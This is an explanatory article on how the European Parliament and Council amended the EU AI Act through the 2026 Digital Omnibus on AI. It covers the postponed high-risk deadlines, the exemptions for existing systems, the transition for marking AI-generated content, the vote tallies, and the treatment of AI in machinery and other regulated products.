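# The Digital Omnibus on AI: how Parliament and Council amended the EU AI Act in 2026

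## What the Commission proposed and how it became law

The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), or AI Omnibus, is a 2026 European Union law that amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It postpones the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, changes how those rules apply to AI inside regulated products, and adds a ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law on 19 November 2025. It then needed the agreement of the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states. Parliament and the Council rewrote much of the Commission's text. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the postponed rules would have started to apply.

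### The AI Act before the amendment

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) has been in force since 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, allows high-risk systems on the market only if they meet a long list of requirements, and requires disclosure or labelling for systems whose main risk is misleading people, such as image generators. It leaves other systems alone. General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPTs or Google's Gemini, have a separate chapter, with duties that depend on their capabilities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the law's timetable, summarises this structure.

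Most of the AI Omnibus concerns high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a product or is itself one. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education and biometrics, so software that ranks job applicants is high-risk. Lawyers call this a stand-alone high-risk system. A product-embedded high-risk system is a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product. An AI system that decides when a lift must brake would be an example.

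The requirements for both kinds cover data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness. These terms are too broad for an engineer to build or test to directly, so harmonised standards are supposed to make them concrete. A European standards body specifies in technical detail what a company should do, and the EU then cites the standard in its gazette, the Official Journal. A provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its name) that follows a cited standard is legally presumed to comply. Without a standard, each provider has to work out alone how much oversight or robustness is enough, and defend that judgement if an authority disagrees.

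The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Its high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2027 for those embedded in products.

### Why the Commission wanted to change it

The standards did not yet exist in late 2025. In May 2023 the Commission had asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce them by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and also missed the August 2025 deadline that the Commission set when it updated the request in June. The first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's researchers. The rest were still in development then.

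Member states were also late in naming the national authorities that would enforce the Act and in designating the conformity assessment bodies, the outside organisations that check certain systems before sale. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cites both delays as reasons to act, along with a shortage of guidance and compliance tools. The Commission worried that companies and public bodies would spend more than planned because they would be preparing for rules without the means to follow them.

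Parliament and Council accepted this diagnosis. Recital 2 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) repeats it almost word for word, including the phrase "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Later events also support it. Under the old date, a provider of recruitment software would have had to meet the full requirements in August 2026 with no harmonised standard to follow. That is a good argument for some delay, but it is much less useful for deciding how long the delay should be or for judging the proposal's other changes, most of which have nothing to do with standards.

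Those other changes came out of a wider political programme. In October 2024 EU leaders called for action on two reports by former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta's on the single market and Mario Draghi's on European competitiveness. A month later, in their Budapest declaration, they called for a "simplification revolution" in EU rules. From February 2025 the Commission responded with ten "omnibus" packages, each amending existing laws to cut paperwork, on subjects from farming to defence. The AI Omnibus is part of the seventh package, according to the Council's press release on the final adoption, which the EU's diplomatic service carries as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

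The Commission consulted widely but did not write an impact assessment, the study that normally compares policy options before a major proposal. Three consultations in spring 2025 drew 718 responses, and a call for evidence that autumn drew another 513. The Commission justified omitting the assessment by arguing that its amendments were "technical in nature" and left no options that it could meaningfully compare. That argument is hard to reconcile with the fact that Council and Parliament both chose another option on the most important point, the start dates.

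### What the proposal contained

The Commission's text had these main elements:

- The high-risk rules would start only once the Commission had confirmed that standards or other support tools were available, with a final date as a backstop.
- Small mid-caps, companies one size above the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, would get relief that the Act already gave to smaller firms.
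- The duty to ensure "AI literacy", meaning that staff understand the AI they work with, would pass from companies to the Commission and the member states.
- Providers who conclude that their system is not high-risk, although it operates in a high-risk area, would no longer have to register it in an EU database.
- Providers and deployers (those who use a system professionally) could process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in any AI system or model, under safeguards.
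- The AI Office, a Commission body, would supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and AI embedded in very large online platforms and search engines.
- Generative AI systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 would have six months to start marking their output as artificial.
- Providers would no longer have to follow a harmonised plan for monitoring their systems after sale.
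- Companies could test more high-risk systems in real-world conditions, and from 2028 the AI Office would run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for trying out new systems.
- Conformity assessment bodies could apply once, not twice, for permission to work under both the AI Act and product safety law.
- The EU's civil aviation regulation would change so that the AI Act's high-risk requirements could fit into it.

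The Commission's proposal contained no new bans. The Commission estimated the savings at roughly €297 million to €433 million and expected the new supervisory work to require 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could redeploy.

The relief for small mid-caps caused little argument. The European Commission argued that these companies grow fast and innovate more than smaller ones but have similar trouble with paperwork, and that a firm should not face all the rules for large enterprises at once because it has hired a few more people. Small mid-caps would get simpler technical documentation, a quality management system proportionate to their size, and special consideration when an authority sets a fine. The Council left most of the proposal unchanged. *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that Parliament's committees kept the simpler documentation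 and made small changes on fines.

The adopted law kept the relief. Recital 6 extends the existing measures to small mid-caps "where appropriate" and on condition that the Act's level of protection is maintained. The Commission's draft had neither qualifier. The limited criticism came from people who wanted more relief. In a statement titled *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe's innovators*, the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) Group in Parliament complained that the compromise left the impact on smaller businesses unresolved.

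### From two mandates to one law

Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the Council and Parliament each adopt a negotiating position, called a mandate. Their negotiators then meet with the Commission in "trilogues" to agree on one text, and both institutions vote on it.

Cyprus held the rotating presidency of the Council in the first half of 2026 and negotiated for the member states. The Council agreed its mandate on 13 March, and the presidency said it had worked "with urgency" in a press release reposted by EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber. Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees shared the file. Each named a rapporteur to steer the text through Parliament: Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group. The committees approved their report on 18 March by 101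 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. The full Parliament adopted its mandate on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026) reported that the negotiators planned their first trilogue for the same day and aimed for a deal in April.

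The legislators were in a hurry because the high-risk requirements for stand-alone systems would apply from 2 August 2026 under the old text unless the amending law was in force by then. Neither the proposal nor a political deal could delay them. In its April client note, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm A&O Shearman thought the new dates were likely to survive the negotiations but still told businesses to keep planning for 2 August.

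This put pressure on both sides in much the same way. The two mandates already contained the same new dates, but neither institution could enact them alone. A dispute over anything else in the package therefore put at risk the one thing both had agreed on, and whichever side held out would share the blame for rules that applied before the standards were ready. Members who saw no need to reopen the AI Act felt less pressure because they could accept the old dates, but they were a small minority in March.

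It was not enough to produce a deal in April. The trilogue late that month failed over Annex I, the list of product safety laws, a dispute that Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives as the reason for the delay. The negotiators met again on 6 May and reached agreement in the early hours of 7 May, with twelve weeks left. (The Committee of the Regions, an advisory body of local and regional politicians, delivered its formal opinion on the proposal that same day, too late to have much effect.)

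On 13 May the member states' ambassadors to the EU approved the deal. They also authorised the presidency to write to Parliament that the Council would accept the text if Parliament adopted it unchanged (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, 2026). Such a letter allows a law to pass at first reading, without a further round of amendments. Parliament's two committees endorsed the agreement on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions.

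Parliament approved the amendments in its final vote on 16 June by a smaller margin than in March, with 423 votes for, 57 against and 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* breaks the result down by political group.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
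| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Non-attached members | 9 | 14 | 5 |

Support fell by 146 votes between March and June while opposition grew by only 12, so most of the lost votes seem to have become abstentions. Three groups to the right of the European People's Party supplied 135 of the 174 abstentions, complaining that the law simplified too little. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Conservatives and Reformists, announced his group's abstention on those grounds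 the day before the vote. The Patriots went further and moved to reject the agreement, but lost by 468 votes to 135.

Renew also thought the simplification did not go far enough, but most of its members voted for the law. The Greens and The Left said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the AI Act at all. Although both groups welcomed the new ban on "nudification" apps, most Greens voted for the law and most of The Left voted against it. Nationality also mattered. Of the 73 French members who voted, 57 abstained, including much of the French Renew and Socialist delegations.

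Ministers in the Council adopted the law on 29 June without debate, at a meeting on employment and social policy, and no member state appears to have opposed it. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2026) record no votes against or abstentions on the AI Omnibus, and they would probably have listed any, since they list every country that dissented on two other laws on the same agenda. In attached statements, Belgium and Greece supported the law but regretted the extra time it allows for labelling AI-generated content. The Commission also complained about two deadlines the law gives it for follow-up work on product rules.

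The European Union's official text cites Parliament's position of 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision of 29 June. The European Parliament's research note gives the adoption date as 29 May, which is wrong and probably a slip for 29 June.

The presidents of the two institutions signed the Regulation on 8 July. By then the text differed from the May deal mainly in technical details, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Official Journal published the Regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old start date of 2 August.

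## When the high-risk rules start: fixed dates instead of a trigger

The Commission's answer to the missing standards was to leave the start date open. The Commission's proposal wrote this into Article 113, the AI Act's timetable, in three steps:

1. The Commission adopts a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" are available. These could be harmonised standards, Commission guidelines or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission issues itself where standards are missing.
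2. A waiting period follows, lasting six months for stand-alone systems and twelve months for product-embedded ones.
3. If there is no decision, or if the waiting period would end too late, the rules start anyway on a longstop date. This is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for product-embedded ones.

The rules would therefore have started at the end of the waiting period or on the longstop date, whichever came first. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date for stand-alone systems, and one after 2 August 2027 would not have changed it for any high-risk system.

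The law firm Kennedys points out in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the trigger was the Commission's decision, not the mere availability of standards. This left the Commission a lot of discretion. It could have confirmed readiness based on guidelines alone, or waited even though most of the standards were out. The draft did not define "adequate" and set no date by which the Commission had to consider whether to confirm readiness.

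### Why Parliament and the Council removed the trigger

In their mandates, the Council and Parliament both deleted the decision and the waiting periods and turned the longstop dates into ordinary start dates. The Council did so first, and Parliament's committees followed with a report that the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes as aligned with the Council on this point.

Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a concern shared by Parliament and the Council that the trigger would make the rules' start date uncertain, and SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* gives predictability and legal certainty as the committees' aim. The concern was reasonable, because a provider of stand-alone systems might have had only six months' notice to finish its documentation, test its system and set up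 a quality management system. National authorities, many of which did not yet exist, would have had the same six months. It probably also mattered that the trigger let the Commission decide when the central part of the AI Act took effect, with no formal role for the two institutions that had passed it.

In recital 40 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Parliament and the Council ask the Commission to have support measures ready "in due time", to "ensure legal certainty and to avoid further delays". Under its own proposal, the Commission would have judged whether the tools were good enough for the rules to start. Now the rules start on fixed dates, and the Commission is supposed to have the tools ready by then. But a recital explains a law and does not bind anyone by itself, and the dates do not move if the Commission is late.

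The postponement covers the first three sections of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. Parliament also secured a small exception for Article 6(5), which obliges the Commission to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission therefore got no extra time to publish them.

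The new dates delay the rules by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by 12 months for product-embedded ones. The gap between the two groups' start dates has shrunk from 12 months to 8, although recital 40 describes the new distinction as consistent with the old one.

### What the fixed dates changed in practice

Suppose the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that enough support was available.

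| | Stand-alone systems | Product-embedded systems |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act before the amendment | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Proposal, readiness confirmed on 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| Proposal, no confirmation | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Adopted law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In this case, the rules for stand-alone systems start three months later under the law than they would have under the proposal, and the rules for product-embedded systems start five months later. In return, companies have known both dates since July 2026 and can plan product launches, budgets and outside assessments around them.

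Companies get this certainty without losing any time to prepare, because the fixed dates can never fall earlier than the trigger would have allowed. But the people whom the systems assess may wait longer for protection. In the example, someone whose job application a recruitment tool rejects in October 2027 would have been protected by the high-risk rules under the proposal but is not under the law.

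How much they lost depends on how likely an early decision was. For stand-alone systems, a decision would have had an effect only if it came before June 2027. By October 2026 only one standard had come out, so the Commission would probably have had to rely on guidelines or common specifications and defend them as adequate against companies that wanted to wait for the remaining standards. It might have done so, but the rules were never likely to start more than a few months early. The certainty of fixed dates seems to have been worth giving up that chance.

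### Systems already on the market

The start dates also determine which existing systems are exempt. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules do not apply to a system that is on the market or in use before those rules start, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The AI Act originally set the cut-off at 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus ties it to the start of the high-risk rules, so it has moved to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for product-embedded ones.

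If a company sells its first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027, a few weeks before the rules start, that copy is exempt, and so is every later copy with the same design, even one that a new customer buys in 2029. Under Recital 39, the exemption depends on the date on which the first unit of a "type and model" reached the EU market, and later units need no extra certification as long as the design stays the same. A competitor that launches a similar tool in January 2028 has to meet all the requirements from the first day.

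The exemption ends if the company makes a significant change to the design. If it rebuilds the tool in 2029 to score video interviews as well as CVs, it will probably have to comply in full, including the conformity assessment. Smaller updates are harder to judge. The original AI Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly one that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. That test is hard to apply to an exempt system, which may never have had a first assessment. In November 2025 the Commission was preparing guidelines on substantial modification, which will matter a lot for software that changes every few weeks.

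Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline. If the company designed its tool for ministries and city councils, both the company and the authorities using the tool must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. The AI Omnibus left this date where it was. Private employers have no such deadline, so an unchanged tool could in principle stay exempt for as long as anyone wants to buy it. (The AI Act's bans apply to old and new systems alike.)

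The Commission proposed the moving cut-off, and neither Parliament nor the Council changed it in substance, as the negotiators' four-column text of 8 May 2026 shows. That text sets the proposal beside the two mandates and the deal. The lack of change is surprising, because the cut-off may be the most lasting effect of the delay. The rules arrive 16 months late, but stand-alone systems launched during those months can stay outside them for much longer. The cut-off also gives providers a reason to launch in autumn 2027 and then change as little as possible, which is a poor incentive for systems that may need correcting.

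### Marking AI-generated content

The institutions did disagree about the length of a shorter transition, for generative AI systems already on the market. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to add machine-readable marking to the output, so that software can detect that it is artificial. This duty began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Omnibus did not postpone it for new systems. Providers of systems already on the market by then would have to add marking to a finished product.

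The Commission proposed six months, until 2 February 2027, and the Council agreed. Parliament wanted three months, until 2 November 2026. Parliament and the Council settled on 2 December 2026.

The transition therefore lasts four months, as recital 38 confirms. The Council's press release on the final adoption, which EEAS carries, gives the length as three months, the figure in Parliament's mandate. The binding date for providers is the one in Article 111(4).

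An image generator launched in July 2026 did not have to mark its pictures until 2 December, while one launched in September had to mark them from its first day. Unlike the exemption for high-risk systems, this one ended on the same day for all providers, even those that had not changed their products.

### The argument over delay

Industry had asked for more time well before the Commission proposed it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause before the AI Act's main obligations applied. The high-risk rules were eventually delayed by less than two years.

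The main argument for delay is cost. A company that interprets the requirements without standards may have to redo the work if a later standard sets a different level of robustness or human oversight. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones. Authorities in different countries might also reach different conclusions about the same product, and where a country had not yet named an authority, the rules would have gone largely unenforced.

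The Commission also argued that its proposal was "not expected to modify" the AI Act's impact on fundamental rights, because it changed neither which systems are regulated nor the substance of the requirements. This is a weak argument for a delay. Even if the requirements stay the same, they protect nobody before December 2027, and the exemption for existing systems reduces the number of systems they will cover.

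Civil society groups opposed the wider digital package on these grounds. In November 2025, days before the Commission published it, more than 120 organisations, including the network European Digital Rights, called the plans the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about postponing the high-risk rules and asked the legislators to consider keeping the original timetable for some duties, such as transparency.

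Their suggestion deserved more attention than it got, because the absence of standards does not justify postponing everything at once. It is a good reason to delay requirements such as robustness, where a company needs to know how to measure robustness and what result is good enough. It is a much weaker reason to delay an employer's duty to tell job applicants that it is using a high-risk system to assess them, which requires no technical standard. The legislators could have split the chapter along these lines or kept the August 2026 cut-off for existing systems. Either would have complicated the timetable, which they were reluctant to do with the old start date approaching in August.

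Delay also hurts companies that prepared for the old date, because they paid for compliance work earlier than they needed to while competitors that waited saved the money. After one postponement, some companies may reasonably bet on another, and the new dates will only be useful for planning if people believe they will hold.

The legal scholar Raposo argues that the law only provides more time. *Die KI-Verordnung nach dem KI-Omnibus* (2026), a guide for member companies from the Bavarian business association vbw, similarly says that the need to act remains and has merely moved to a later date. This is right about the start dates, since postponing them does not produce standards or staff authorities. But it understates the effect on systems launched before the new dates, some of which will never have to comply. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends mostly on what the standards bodies do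 with the extra time.

### Standards since the law was adopted

Only one standard, on quality management, had been published by October 2026. It covers who at a provider is responsible for compliance, how the provider controls design changes, and how it keeps records. This is useful, and companies can begin on it now, but it does not cover how the maker of a recruitment tool should test its training data for bias or how much human oversight is enough.

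After a standard is published, the Commission still has to cite it in the Official Journal, and companies then need time to apply it. A standard that becomes available in November 2027 will therefore be of little help to a provider of stand-alone systems that has to comply from 2 December.

In recital 21 of the AI Omnibus, Parliament and the Council ask the Commission to order further standards for companies that must follow both the AI Act and a product safety law. These standards are supposed to build on the AI Act's own, most of which do not exist yet.

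If the remaining harmonised standards are late, the rules start anyway. The standards are voluntary, so a provider can show in other ways that its system meets the requirements, but in 2025 the Commission called complying without them too costly.

Late standards could also create a bottleneck at conformity assessment bodies, the outside organisations that check compliance, just as the rules begin. Most makers of stand-alone systems assess their own compliance, with or without standards. Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If neither exists, they need an outside assessment body, and member states have been slow to designate those too. A similar condition applies to manufacturers whose product safety law lets them avoid an outside assessment by following standards.

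The Commission can soften this in two ways. It can adopt common specifications, which give the same presumption of compliance as a standard. The AI Act allows this when the standards bodies miss their deadline, as they have. The Commission can also publish guidance, and the AI Omnibus sets deadlines for some of it. Guidelines on combining the AI Act with product safety laws are due by 1 August 2027, a year before the product rules start. Guidance on monitoring systems after sale, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027, which gives providers of stand-alone systems three months to use it before their rules start.

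The Commission can no longer influence the start dates, and moving them again would take another amending law. The AI Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, under heavy time pressure. At the same pace, the Commission would have to propose a second postponement by the end of March 2027 for it to be in force before 2 December.

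## AI inside machinery, medical devices and other regulated products

By March 2026, Parliament and the Council had agreed on when the rules for AI systems built into products should start to apply. They still disagreed about whether those rules should apply through the AI Act or through the safety laws for each type of product.

Annex I of the AI Act lists product safety laws in two sections. Products under a Section A law must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly, as well as the product law. Very little of the AI Act applies directly to products under a Section B law, such as cars and aircraft. Their manufacturers follow detailed rules for the sector, and the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes those rules. Before the AI Omnibus, Section A covered twelve kinds of product: machinery, toys, recreational boats, lifts, equipment for explosive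 atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood).

### The complaint about double rules

A company that sells a scanner with tumour-detection software already has to manage risks, run a quality management system and document its design under EU medical device law. The AI Act adds its own AI-specific versions of all three requirements, in different words. DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association for the digital industry, argued in its February 2026 position paper, *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification*, that AI requirements for regulated products should come only through the product laws. The Commission had set a good precedent in December 2025 by proposing, separately from the AI Omnibus, to move medical devices to Section B. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the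 same for comparable sectors.

The argument for also applying the AI Act to these products is that it covers different risks from product law. Recital 37 of the final law lists bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. A general duty to make a scanner safe does not explicitly require its maker to check whether the training data included enough patients with dark skin or a rare condition. The AI Act also lets companies add its risk and quality checks to the systems they already run. A Section A product goes through one conformity assessment under its product law, which includes the AI requirements.

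This answers the claim that companies must do everything twice, but companies still have to work out where two long legal texts overlap, and a small manufacturer may have to pay a consultant to do it. The legislators themselves seem to have been undecided about how much the laws overlap. They wrote in recital 37 that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, but in recital 42 that the AI Act and machinery law "might lead to overlaps".

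### What Parliament and the Council wanted

The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026), which two of its committees adopted in March, proposed abolishing Section A and moving all twelve product areas to Section B. The full Parliament largely confirmed the committees' text, according to MLex.

Parliament's text also amended each of the twelve product laws so that the AI Act's technical requirements, from data quality to human oversight, would be "deemed" essential safety requirements under that law. A lift maker would have had to meet them as part of lift law, without waiting for the Commission to write further rules. The Commission could have adapted the requirements to each sector but not gone beyond the AI Act. An official whom Agence Europe quoted in May overstated the effect of Parliament's text by describing it as exempting some sectors from the high-risk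 rules.

Parliament's plan would have carried over the AI Act's requirements for the system itself, but not the Act's duties for the companies that make and use it, such as reporting serious incidents. Parliament expected later changes to the product laws to fill any remaining gaps.

The Council left Section A unchanged in its mandate. It dealt with the overlap by asking the Commission for guidance on how manufacturers could meet both sets of rules with as little burden as possible, as SCL reports. Parliament also wanted a narrower test for which AI components count as high-risk, and the Council's mandate had no equivalent, according to Mondaq.

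Some member states supported the Council's position more firmly than others. Agence Europe's *AI omnibus*, a report from the eve of the final negotiations, lists Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary among the opponents of Parliament's plan. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said Spain supported simplification but opposed deregulation. Germany's position was closer to Parliament's. On 30 April, Markus Richter, a state secretary in Germany's digital ministry, proposed moving only the industrial laws to Section B.

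### How the April trilogue failed

Richter made that proposal two days after the trilogue of 28 April broke down. Conventus Law attributes the breakdown to the unresolved issue of conformity assessment for AI in Annex I products. techUK's *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) similarly attributes it to disagreement over the relationship between the AI Act and product safety law.

Other points were also open, including the AI Office's powers, the new bans and the deadlines for regulatory sandboxes. But an official told Agence Europe that the two sides were not far apart on these, and that the main issue left was the move from Section A to Section B. This dispute alone therefore seems to have prevented a deal in April.

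Before the next meeting, negotiators' staff discussed four possible solutions: limiting AI Act duties where product law protected people equally well, issuing more guidance, classifying fewer product components as high-risk, and changing how the AI Act applied to some products. The negotiators used all four in the agreement they reached on 7 May, after about nine hours of talks.

| | Parliament's mandate | Council's mandate | Adopted law |
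|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Move to Section B | Keep in Section A | Section B |
| The other eleven product areas | Move to Section B | Keep in Section A | Section A, with a way to limit duties |
| Test for safety components | Narrow it | Leave it | Narrower, but dangerous failures still count |
| Single application for conformity assessment bodies | Delete | Keep | Kept |

Parliament gave up more of its plan than the Council did, since eleven of the twelve areas stayed in Section A. The Council conceded on machinery and accepted a new way for the Commission to disapply parts of the AI Act for everything else in that section. Parliament presented the machinery change in its press release as an end to overlapping rules. The result is close to what Germany had suggested a week earlier, although Richter's phrase "industrial regulation" could have covered more than machinery.

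### Machinery moves to Section B

Machinery has been in Section B since 27 July 2026. An AI system can still be high-risk because it is a safety component of a machine, but the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the essential health and safety rules for machines. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules start for other products.

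The Commission has less freedom over machinery than over other Section B sectors. It must adopt new rules that give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, whereas in aviation, for example, it only has to take the Act's requirements into account. The machinery rules must reflect the Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. In this respect, the final law carries over more of the AI Act than Parliament's mandate would have.

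The drawback of the adopted text is that the technical requirements apply to machines only once the Commission has acted. Under Parliament's text, they would have become part of machinery law automatically.

### Limiting duties for everything else

For the eleven remaining areas, new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit specific AI Act duties on two conditions. The product law must protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the duty being limited, and the limitation must not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection. The Commission must specify which systems and duties the limitation covers and under what conditions it applies.

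For the tumour-detection scanner, it might find that the risk management file under medical device law already covers most of what the AI Act requires, and limit the Act's risk management duty. Limiting the Act's rules for training data would be harder to justify unless medical device law contained equally specific rules. Article 2(13) covers the technical requirements and most duties of providers, importers and distributors, but not the duties of deployers, so a hospital using the scanner keeps all its duties.

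The Commission must adopt these limitations by 2 August 2027 as delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. The Council's press release on the final adoption calls them implementing acts. This is probably a mistake rather than the result of a late change, because recital 3b of the 13 May compromise text already refers to delegated acts.

The difference matters because each limitation removes part of a law that Parliament and the Council wrote together. A delegated act under Article 2(13) enters into force only if neither institution objects within three months, a period either can extend to six. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power. With an implementing act, a committee of national officials usually votes on the Commission's draft.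 Parliament can complain that the Commission has exceeded its powers, but it cannot stop the act.

The veto reduces the time manufacturers have to prepare. If the Commission adopts an act on the last permitted day and one institution extends the scrutiny period, the act could enter into force as late as February 2028. A medical device company would then have six months to adjust its compliance work before the high-risk rules start.

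### What counts as a safety component

All of this concerns only high-risk AI systems. A component is high-risk if it meets two conditions, both of which the AI Omnibus changed. It must be a safety component, and the product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body.

Under the original AI Act, a component was a safety component if it performed a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The amended Article 3(14) adds a definition of "safety function", which requires that the component's intended purpose be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Under Article 6(1a), systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control do not qualify. But under Article 6(1b), such a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety.

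A gas cooker might have an AI feature that adjusts the flame to a recipe. Article 6(1a) appears to exclude this feature because it is there for convenience and has no safety function. But if a fault could turn up the flame under a pan of oil while the cook is out of the room, Article 6(1b) removes that exclusion. The feature would then be high-risk, because gas appliances need an outside assessment. A feature that only suggests recipes on a screen would not be high-risk.

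Classification is harder if the cooker also has an ordinary thermostat that cuts off the gas when a pan overheats. The manufacturer will argue that a fault in the AI feature endangers nobody because the thermostat would still cut off the gas. Article 6(1b) does not specify whether to judge the feature alone or together with the product's other safeguards. Parliament's mandate would have favoured the manufacturer slightly more, because it excluded convenience features unless their failure would "directly" create a risk, a word the final text omits. The general definition covers failures that endanger property, but Article 6(1b) refers only to health and safety, so a convenience feature that could ruin a kitchen without hurting anyone may not be covered.

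The new definition is therefore a smaller concession to industry than it looks, because a company cannot take a dangerous feature out of the high-risk category by marketing it as a convenience. Manufacturers benefit more clearly from Article 6(1c), under which an outside assessment no longer counts toward high-risk classification if the product needs it only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

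### A safety stop in a factory and in a lift

Suppose one company makes a camera system that stops a cutting machine when a worker's hand comes too close, and another makes one that stops a lift when someone is caught in the doorway. Both systems are safety components because they exist to prevent injuries. Assume that both products need an outside assessment and both companies launch in September 2028.

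The lift company must comply with the AI Act directly. It must test its training data, document the system, provide for human oversight and set up a quality management system, except where the Commission has used Article 2(13) to limit a duty. An assessment body checks compliance with the AI requirements as part of the normal procedure under lift law. The business that runs the lift has duties as a deployer, such as using the system according to its instructions.

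The machine company needs to consult only the Machinery Regulation. If the Commission has added requirements similar to the AI Act's, the company has to build and test its system in much the same way as under the Act. It can follow the AI Act's harmonised standards until there are equivalent ones for machinery.

Unlike the business that runs the lift, the factory that buys the machine is not covered by the AI Act's duties for deployers, and the Commission does not have to copy them into machinery law. One of those duties is to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. General workplace safety law still protects the person at the cutting machine, but that person no longer has a specific right to be told about the camera.

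The two systems would differ much more if the Commission were late. The lift company would have to comply with the full AI Act, because the Commission would not yet have adopted an act limiting its duties. The machine company would have to follow only the existing machinery rules, because the AI Act's requirements do not apply again if the rules meant to replace them are missing. Workers would bear the risk of that delay.

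### Objections from both sides

Industry welcomed the change for machinery but was unhappy with the outcome for other products. In *AI omnibus* (2026), published on the day of the deal, DIGITALEUROPE called the machinery change a breakthrough that would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year. It complained that medical technology had been left behind, even though, by its count, 95% of companies in that sector are small or medium-sized.

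The savings figure is the association's own and probably too optimistic. It assumes that manufacturers will avoid a double conformity assessment, but the AI Act already combined the two procedures, and machine makers will still have to meet AI requirements under machinery law. How much they save depends on how far the Commission simplifies those requirements while keeping the protection consistent. The complaint about medical devices is stronger, because the Commission had proposed to move that sector and it is hard to see why the overlap justifies a transfer for machinery but not for medical devices. Article 2(13) may give medical device companies some of the same relief, but they will not know how much until the Commission has acted.

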